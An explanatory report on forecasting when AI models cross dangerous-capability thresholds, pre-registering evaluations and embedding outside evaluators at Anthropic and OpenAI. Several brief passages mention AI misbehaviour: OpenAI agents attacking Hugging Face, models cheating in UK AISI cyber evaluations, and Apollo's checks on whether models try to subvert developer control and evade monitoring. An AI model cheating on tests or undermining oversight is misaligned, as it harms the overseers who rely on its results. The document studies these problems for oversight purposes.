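A year before the Institute's survey, Google DeepMind researchers built and ran their own tests for a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion, cyberattack, self-proliferation (a model's ability to keep copies of itself running) and a model's reasoning about its own situation. They also hired eight superforecasters to predict, among other things, when models would reach certain results. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about this work, a company researcher reported that the forecasters expected models to reach some critical levels as early as 2025 or 2027.

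The superforecasters had no product to launch and no safeguards to pay for, so they had little reason to skew their forecasts. But DeepMind's staff still decided how to run the tests, which greatly affected the scores. The researcher reported that most scores rose by 10 or 20% between two generations of Gemini, and that a few weeks of elicitation then added roughly another 30%. A forecaster would have had to predict how much effort DeepMind's staff would put into elicitation, as well as how good the next model would be.

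The same applies to any outside forecaster who relies on a developer's verdict. A developer that hires outsiders no longer influences the forecast, but it still influences the result used to judge it.

DeepMind's researcher also acknowledged that the tests were well below the level at which drastic action would be justified, and that their connection to real threats was "very rough". Even if the superforecasters predicted every score perfectly, someone at the company would still have to decide whether a model had become dangerous.

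### Forecasting what OpenAI would announce

Public forecasting questions often depend on a developer's announcement because nothing else is available to settle them. In a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk levels, and five were about the best score on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

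| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity level rises from "Low" to "Medium" | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI's model autonomy level rises from "Low" to "Medium" | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rises from "Medium" to "High" | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion level rises from "Medium" to "High" | 40% | Void |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
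| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The persuasion question became void because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the cybersecurity and autonomy questions remained valid only because two models had already reached "Medium" under the old framework.

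The weapons question resolved "yes" under the new framework, although OpenAI had replaced the old category with one for biological and chemical threats. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. When OpenAI first treated a model as "High", it said it lacked definitive evidence of such help, and the laboratory trial from the same summer gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's conclusion.

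The forecasters' measured accuracy depends largely on how the weapons question resolved. On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If the weapons question had resolved "no", the average would be 0.12.

On the benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice and seriously wrong only on Cybench. The numerical scores also allow a better check than is possible with OpenAI's three yes-or-no answers. Some participants gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true score, and across the five benchmarks an average of 81% of these ranges contained it.

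Developers still had some influence over the forecasting questions about benchmarks. Some people forecast low Cybench scores because they expected companies to withhold high ones to avoid scrutiny. For FrontierMath, participants saw a starting score of about 24% from OpenAI's own test of o3, but Epoch AI's tests settled the question, and o3's highest score on those was about 19%. People who extended the trend from OpenAI's figure therefore started too high. Outside control does not guarantee a stable test either, since OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

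People can usually agree on whether an announcement happened, which is an advantage of asking about one. *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, a version of the autonomy question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether a system will "be reported by OpenAI" as reaching the level, so participants are clearly forecasting OpenAI's report.

Even so, a precautionary classification can leave the answer to a forecasting question in doubt. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, lists public forecasts of a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" level for weapons by the end of the year and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce that a model was at ASL-3. By then, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Some participants may not have updated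 their forecasts, but others had good reason to wonder whether the question would resolve as "yes" if a developer said only that it could not rule out the capability.

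## Registering the test in advance, from clinical trials to AI evaluations

When a forecasting question depends on a developer's announcement, the developer can choose the test after people have made their forecasts. Pre-registration takes away much of that choice. It means publishing or depositing the test, the analysis and the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

Medicine has long dealt with a similar conflict of interest, because drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick any outcome that makes the treatment look effective. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. With 20 unrelated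 outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing their results.

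Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, the researchers might have presented those benefits as their main results, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

However, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, and other things changed around the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

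Their list of trials suggests that a change in what the trials measured may also have contributed to the drop. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, the primary outcome was an intermediate measure such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Such measures are often easier to improve than survival. But this change can't explain the whole drop, because among the trials that measured illness or death, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit and only one of the 21 later ones did.

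A success rate of 8% is also unusually low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials across medicine and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Comparing papers with their plans

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 had reported the outcomes their researchers named before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines that require authors to report these outcomes and declare any changes.

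Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

One missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%, so the figure does not mean that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether the discrepancies would harm patients. But 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether.

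The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could make the comparison, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that plans can be mistaken, and that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". The guidelines already allow for mistaken plans by letting researchers change their outcomes as long as they say so.

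Registration seems to have some effect even when no one compares the result with the plan. Researchers reported three-quarters of their primary outcomes correctly even though the journals did little to enforce this, and the heart researchers published disappointing primary results when many had a better result available. Registration probably restrains people who worry about getting caught, as well as those who would otherwise fool themselves. But researchers still made undeclared changes in most of the 67 trials, and the journals published those papers. Outsiders found the changes by spending hours on each paper.

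### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI came close to registering a capability forecast in 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, the company said it had registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before training finished. It said the predictions used only information available before training began, including results from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

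The prediction concerned the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI assumed that the pass rate would rise with computing power, C, according to a simple formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

OpenAI fitted the constants a and b to the smaller models' results, then used the formula to predict a larger model's pass rate. It had therefore fixed the model, the problems and the prediction method in advance, and a computer could check the answers.

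But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, presumably because the smaller models solved them too rarely to give a reliable pass rate. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and published a graph only for the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company who had held a copy of the predictions, so readers had to trust its account of what it had predicted and when.

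Omitting the hardest problems would matter more in a forecast of a dangerous capability. The tasks of most concern are often those that current models almost never complete, and this method has the least data on such tasks.

Predictions of this kind also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar formula and found that the exponent b rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts increased. If a small model has a pass rate of 5%, the predicted rate for a model with a thousand times as much computing power is 27% with the lower exponent and 80% with the higher one. A registered prediction therefore has to include the number of attempts.

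OpenAI hoped that registering predictions before training large models would become a common goal in the field. But most of the registered AI studies from 2025 and 2026 described here came from researchers outside the leading companies.

### Registered AI studies and proposals

The closest example for a dangerous capability is the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which Hong and colleagues registered before participants started work. They registered the statistical plan later, but before they learned which group each result came from. Two funders, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. The main result showed no detectable benefit from AI, although the AI group led at most of the individual stages. Registration made it hard for anyone to present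 that lead as the main result.

A developer can also register a test of its own model. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four pass criteria on a public site and filed an amendment about 15 hours later to cover the version intended for release. Li had not yet run that version on the test, but disclosed that three choices, including the decision not to use a larger base model, drew on an earlier version's test results. The test was therefore not completely new to the released model's designer.

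*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register an experiment and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't keep adjusting their prompts until that model gives the desired answer, because it does not exist when they register. To test the proposal, Thomas and colleagues gave models pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time, so a set-up that chose the second day much more often had produced a false effect. These effects failed to recur on the next model in 32 of 44 cases (73%). In the preregistered part of the study, which included a second task, six of seven false effects failed to recur.

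Much of this could be luck. A set-up counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, and a model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. So if the models were only guessing, about 69% of the false effects would fail to recur. A registration that filters out lucky results is still useful, but the study gives less assurance about set-ups with a real bias. Unlike these researchers, an AI developer also builds the next model and can train it with the registered test in mind.

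Several groups now recommend registration for AI evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) suggests registering the analysis, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a test's designers registered their plans before building it. The evaluation protocol PREP-Eval (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) includes time-stamped registration as a step. Some of its authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which receives companies' forecasts under the Code of Practice.

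McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) are more specific about thresholds. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, they ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, developers must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer could meet the literal requirement by admitting that it had registered nothing, but the sample text sets a higher standard. In it, an imaginary developer gives the British and American governments' AI testing institutes a list of five conditions, any three of which would move its model to a higher risk tier. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

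### A registration for one forecast

METR's draft framework defines its first cyber tier precisely enough for a developer to register a forecast about it. The registration could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% chance of crossing the threshold by 31 December 2027 |
| Threshold | The model solves at least half of the attack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. This wording settles the forecast even if the developer later changes its policy |
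| Model | The most capable model the developer has finished training by that date, released or not, in the version without safety training. The developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Tasks | 200 challenges. The developer gets 100 now. The resolver keeps the other 100 sealed until the developer has frozen the model, prompts and tools |
| Elicitation | At least four weeks' work by six specialists, with $500,000 of computing. In the final run, the model submits one answer per task |
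| Refusals | The tester retries once, then counts a failure |
| Runs | One by the developer and one by an outside evaluator. The higher score counts |
| Pass mark | 50% for a single run, raised to 52% because the higher of two scores counts |
| Resolver | A named outside organisation that receives a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and publishes its decision by 31 March 2028 |
| Broken tasks | The resolver removes them from both runs before seeing either total. If it removes more than 20, both sides run a sealed reserve set |
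| Leaked tasks | The resolver removes them under the same rule |
| Verdict | "Shown" if the higher score is at least 52%, "ruled out" if both scores are below 45%, otherwise "undetermined" |
| Changes | Each change carries a date and a reason. Nobody can change the rules after the resolver opens the sealed tasks |

Even the rule for counting refusals could decide the result. Suppose the model solves 92 of 200 tasks, refuses 20 and fails the rest. It scores 46% if refusals count as failures, 51% if the tester leaves them out, and 56% if they count as successes, as they do under OpenAI's rule. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to choose a rule in advance. It also asks them to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which would help a resolver see how much elicitation a developer had done.

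The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. It lets the outside evaluator confirm that both sides tested the same model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, for example, tested different versions of o3.

Resolvers would probably use the rule on broken tasks often. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had to decide whether to count a success that depended on a key it had accidentally exposed. A resolver can make such decisions more fairly before learning whether one extra task would change the verdict.

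The resolver also needs to see what the developer did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. Here, that would include the elicitation log and the model's attempts at each task. Comparing the developer's report with the registration should take much less time than running the test. The 20 models in the study by Thomas and colleagues came from four companies over about ten months. At seven hours each, the longest a COMPare check took, one person could check 20 registrations in less than four weeks.

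A registration for a biology test would also need to state what a pass or a fail would establish about the threshold, because a written exam is only a proxy for a model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory. The developer would have to justify that interpretation in advance, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. Registration would stop the developer from changing the interpretation after seeing the score, but it could not make the exam a better measure of danger.

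### When two runs disagree

Suppose the developer's run scores 46% and the outside evaluator's scores 55%. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Luck alone would produce a gap of at least nine points about 7% of the time.

That probably makes luck look more plausible than it is, because both sides used the same tasks. Models solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repeat runs vary less than the simple formula implies. If the model had a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the test and a 10% chance in the other half, the gap would have a standard error of 3 points. Luck would then produce a 9-point gap less than once in 300 comparisons, and the resolver should look for a difference in elicitation.

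Whether the model passes depends on the rule for combining these scores. It passes if the scores are averaged, since the average of 50.5% is just above a 50% mark, or if the higher score counts. If a third run breaks the tie, the result depends on that run alone.

The table gives the approximate chance that each rule produces a "yes", assuming the runs are independent. The pass mark is 50% except in the last column.

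| Model's true success rate | Developer's run alone | Average of two | Third run if the first two disagree | Higher of two | Higher of two, with a 52% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 49% |
| 55% | 92% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| 55%, but weak elicitation costs the developer's run 10 points | 8% | 50% | 86% | 93% | 81% |

When both sides do their work well, averaging their results is about as accurate as holding a third run, without the extra cost and delay. But averaging lets the developer pull the result down. If the outside evaluator measures 55%, any score below 45% from the developer produces a "no".

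A third run makes this harder if someone other than the developer conducts it. But it would take several more weeks, and the developer would need to decide which safeguards to use in the meantime.

If the higher score counts, the developer gains least from weak elicitation. But the higher of two equally good runs averages about 2 points above the model's true success rate. Raising the pass mark to 52% corrects for this. The registration also has to limit the number of runs, because the best of ten would average more than 5 points too high.

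This rule suits dangerous capabilities because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and weak elicitation can only hide an ability. But a developer that wants a "yes" could inflate the score by training the model on the 100 tasks the developer already has, so the resolver would have to check for leaks and cheating before accepting the higher score.

### Keeping a fixed test useful

One objection to registering a test is that it may soon become too easy for models. The best published score on FrontierMath rose from about 25% to 87% in eighteen months. This matters less for a single forecast, because the test only has to measure ability well near the pass mark. If a later model scores 99%, the forecast about the first model to reach that mark is still settled. The developer will need harder tasks for its next threshold, and may have to fix faulty ones.

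Developers can deal with this by numbering each version of a test and naming the version in the forecast. When they introduce a new version, they can run several models on both, which is called a bridging run. If models that score 50% on the old test score about 41% on the new one, a pass mark of 41% on the new test is roughly equivalent to 50% on the old. A comparison based on one model has a standard error of about 5 points, so developers would need several models with scores near the pass mark. Anthropic did something similar when it published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result under both of Deloitte's marking schemes. Bridging runs are much less useful when the new test measures a different skill, as when a laboratory trial replaces a written exam.

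Another objection is that the tasks may leak into training data. If 20 of the 200 tasks leaked and a model that would otherwise have scored 46% solved all of them, its score would rise to 51%. Comparing the two halves might not reveal the leak. If all 20 were among the tasks the developer already had, the model would score about 57% on those and 46% on the sealed ones, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the resolver would also have to search the training data for the tasks.

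A sealed deposit reduces this risk. The resolver can publish a fingerprint of the sealed tasks on the day of registration, so anyone who later receives the tasks can confirm they are unchanged. For hazardous tasks, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent third party, which would provide a statement for the developer's report.

Secure computing environments may also keep the tasks secret during the test. Those described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) run only code approved by both sides and hide each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments.

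A developer that has seen the sealed tasks could train its next model on them, so later tests need new tasks. One expert would need 800 hours to confirm that 100 tasks take eight hours each, and estimating the median time requires several experts.

The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed test can miss new elicitation methods. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, people often find ways to improve a model's performance after its release. The registration should therefore set a minimum amount of elicitation and let both sides use any method available by the test date, provided they record and share it with each other.

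If someone discovers a better method later, the developer may need to strengthen its safeguards immediately. The developer can set a rule in advance for whether the forecast should change too. The registration could allow the resolver to repeat the test once, twelve months later, with the same tasks and pass mark. The tasks would no longer be secret, but the fingerprint would show that the developer had not trained the model on them since the first test. Without a limit on repeats, researchers could keep looking for better methods until a "no" became a "yes", but nobody would scrutinize a "yes" in the same way.

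## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A resolver would need elicitation logs and other records that developers normally keep private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began opening some of their internal records to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like" access. The promises followed an attack that summer by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before release, and some of the risk depends on how well they monitor that use.

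### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

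Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months when the company made its announcement, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as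 it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. The central estimate there was just below the threshold of two, and Anthropic added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

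Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers learned how close the figure was only because METR had seen both versions and had the right to publish.

METR's own evidence is also inconclusive. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

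Someone would also have to interpret the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling plausibly caused by AI, which might or might not cover that case. The policy also uses the pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline, while METR used a later period. If progress was faster in that later period, a 1.9-fold increase over METR's baseline could be more than a doubling under the policy.

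Readers cannot assess most of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said it was removing details that might help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

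### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
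|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behaviour | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
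| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its own tools for analysing models' internal workings | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, acknowledges that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

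Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. A model can cross a capability threshold months before its release, so a similar rule in a study of dangerous capabilities could keep the public from learning that a forecast event had happened. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints to the committee. At least one body above the company's management would therefore know about a problem Transluce found in an unreleased model.

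Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ended elicitation early because the score was approaching the pass mark. Apollo could publish that only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as a dated message.

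Informal conversations of this kind may also be rare. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

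Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI chose good partners for valuable work but has not kept its September promise. He makes an exception for Goodfire, whose role looks to him more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Observers, for now

Some of these evaluators can choose what to test. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and designs its own elicitation experiments. Transluce can use some of its own tests, and Apollo can test models independently. But none of them sets the pass mark for a capability threshold or decides whether a model has crossed one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make that decision, and OpenAI relies on its own "holistic judgment". OpenAI's first assessments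 concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them, so they would not produce a score for biology or cyberattack capabilities.

The evaluators therefore observe the developers' forecasts but do not resolve them. They can still influence a resolution by disagreeing in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and said it expected the public report to reflect them. Anthropic still wrote the argument and judged whether it was good enough.

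Other forecasters can also use an observer's findings to settle a question without asking the developer. A forecasting site could ask whether METR will report, by the end of 2027, that Anthropic is improving its models at least twice as fast as in a named earlier period. Anthropic could not decide the answer, but it could end METR's access, so the question would have to say what happens if METR publishes no estimate. Cancelling the question would let Anthropic erase an embarrassing forecast by shutting METR out, and counting it as "no" would reward Anthropic for doing so. It would be better to have someone else settle the question using public benchmark scores.

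### What counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on all frontier AI companies to meet at least five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
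- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them air their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
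- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement comes close to meeting the last condition, but OpenAI's does not. Both fall short on redactions. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment went well beyond protecting critical interests, and Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of non-public information in general. But a company could meet all five conditions and still decide for itself whether its model had crossed a threshold, because the letter's conditions cover access and openness but not who makes that decision.

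The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as one example of suitable terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have used the standard, which includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their access and possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes that conflict-of-interest policies in medicine and science closed long ago.

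One loophole is that the checklist's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors while evaluating it. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to join next month, can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and that METR still recorded a "no" for simultaneous employment.

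Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor could control an evaluator. The AEF-1 standard says that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being invited back.

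Existing rules and disclosures partly address this concern. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer, although the checklist has no question about one. METR disclosed the job talks in the section of its report that Bak-Coleman cites. It also has its own conflict-of-interest policy and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. People involved in the Forum had sent Bak-Coleman the standard, apparently in reply to an earlier critical post. Bak-Coleman's next post was about the standard.

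Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive. The American heart associations whose rules Bak-Coleman quotes go beyond disclosure by letting a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone with a job offer help run the tests but not draw the conclusions.

Evaluators' dependence on future access is harder to fix. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the design of the process and some of its judgment calls. The Forum's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and lost funding, but a company can always retaliate by declining to renew an agreement and give another reason. A law that guaranteed access would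 help much more than a longer checklist.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have government authority, whereas Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR had only about 35 employees, many with friends at AI companies, and the free tokens it accepts are worth a lot of money. METR has since become harder to dismiss as too small or too friendly, though Gyges's point about authority still stands. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*, and in November it published an estimate that was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own public statement.

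### Checking what a company has claimed

Apollo's work at OpenAI is organised around claims that evidence could contradict. It will assess four of them:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but a search that finds none only puts an upper limit on how common attempts are. Suppose a company's models carry out a million internal tasks a day and an evaluator checks 10,000 of them at random without finding an attempt. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that attempts occur in fewer than about 0.03% of tasks, which still allows for up to about 300 a day. This limit assumes that the evaluator would recognise every attempt it saw.

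An embedded evaluator can treat a threshold forecast in the same way, except for the probability itself. If a developer gives a 20% chance that its model will cross a threshold, neither outcome refutes that estimate. But when the developer resolves the forecast as "no", it makes several claims that the evaluator could check. It may claim that the model scored 46%, that no other run scored higher, that the team spent the promised four weeks on elicitation, and that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing a result. The evaluator should be able to confirm or refute each of these from the logs. The developer also implies that the model could not have passed with better elicitation, which the evaluator could test with a run of its own.

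Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, focuses on the risk of humans losing control of AI. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators spend less effort confirming claims and more producing new evidence, much as scientists do, and that they publish as much of it as they can so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions.

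This objection applies more to vague capability thresholds than to precise ones. METR's example of a cyber tier is precise enough to audit because it has a numerical pass mark, but Anthropic's research threshold is not. When METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, it had to decide what to measure before it could check anything, which is the kind of investigation Cotra recommends. If a threshold is vague, an evaluator who only checks the company's paperwork might confirm every figure and still not know whether the model has crossed it.

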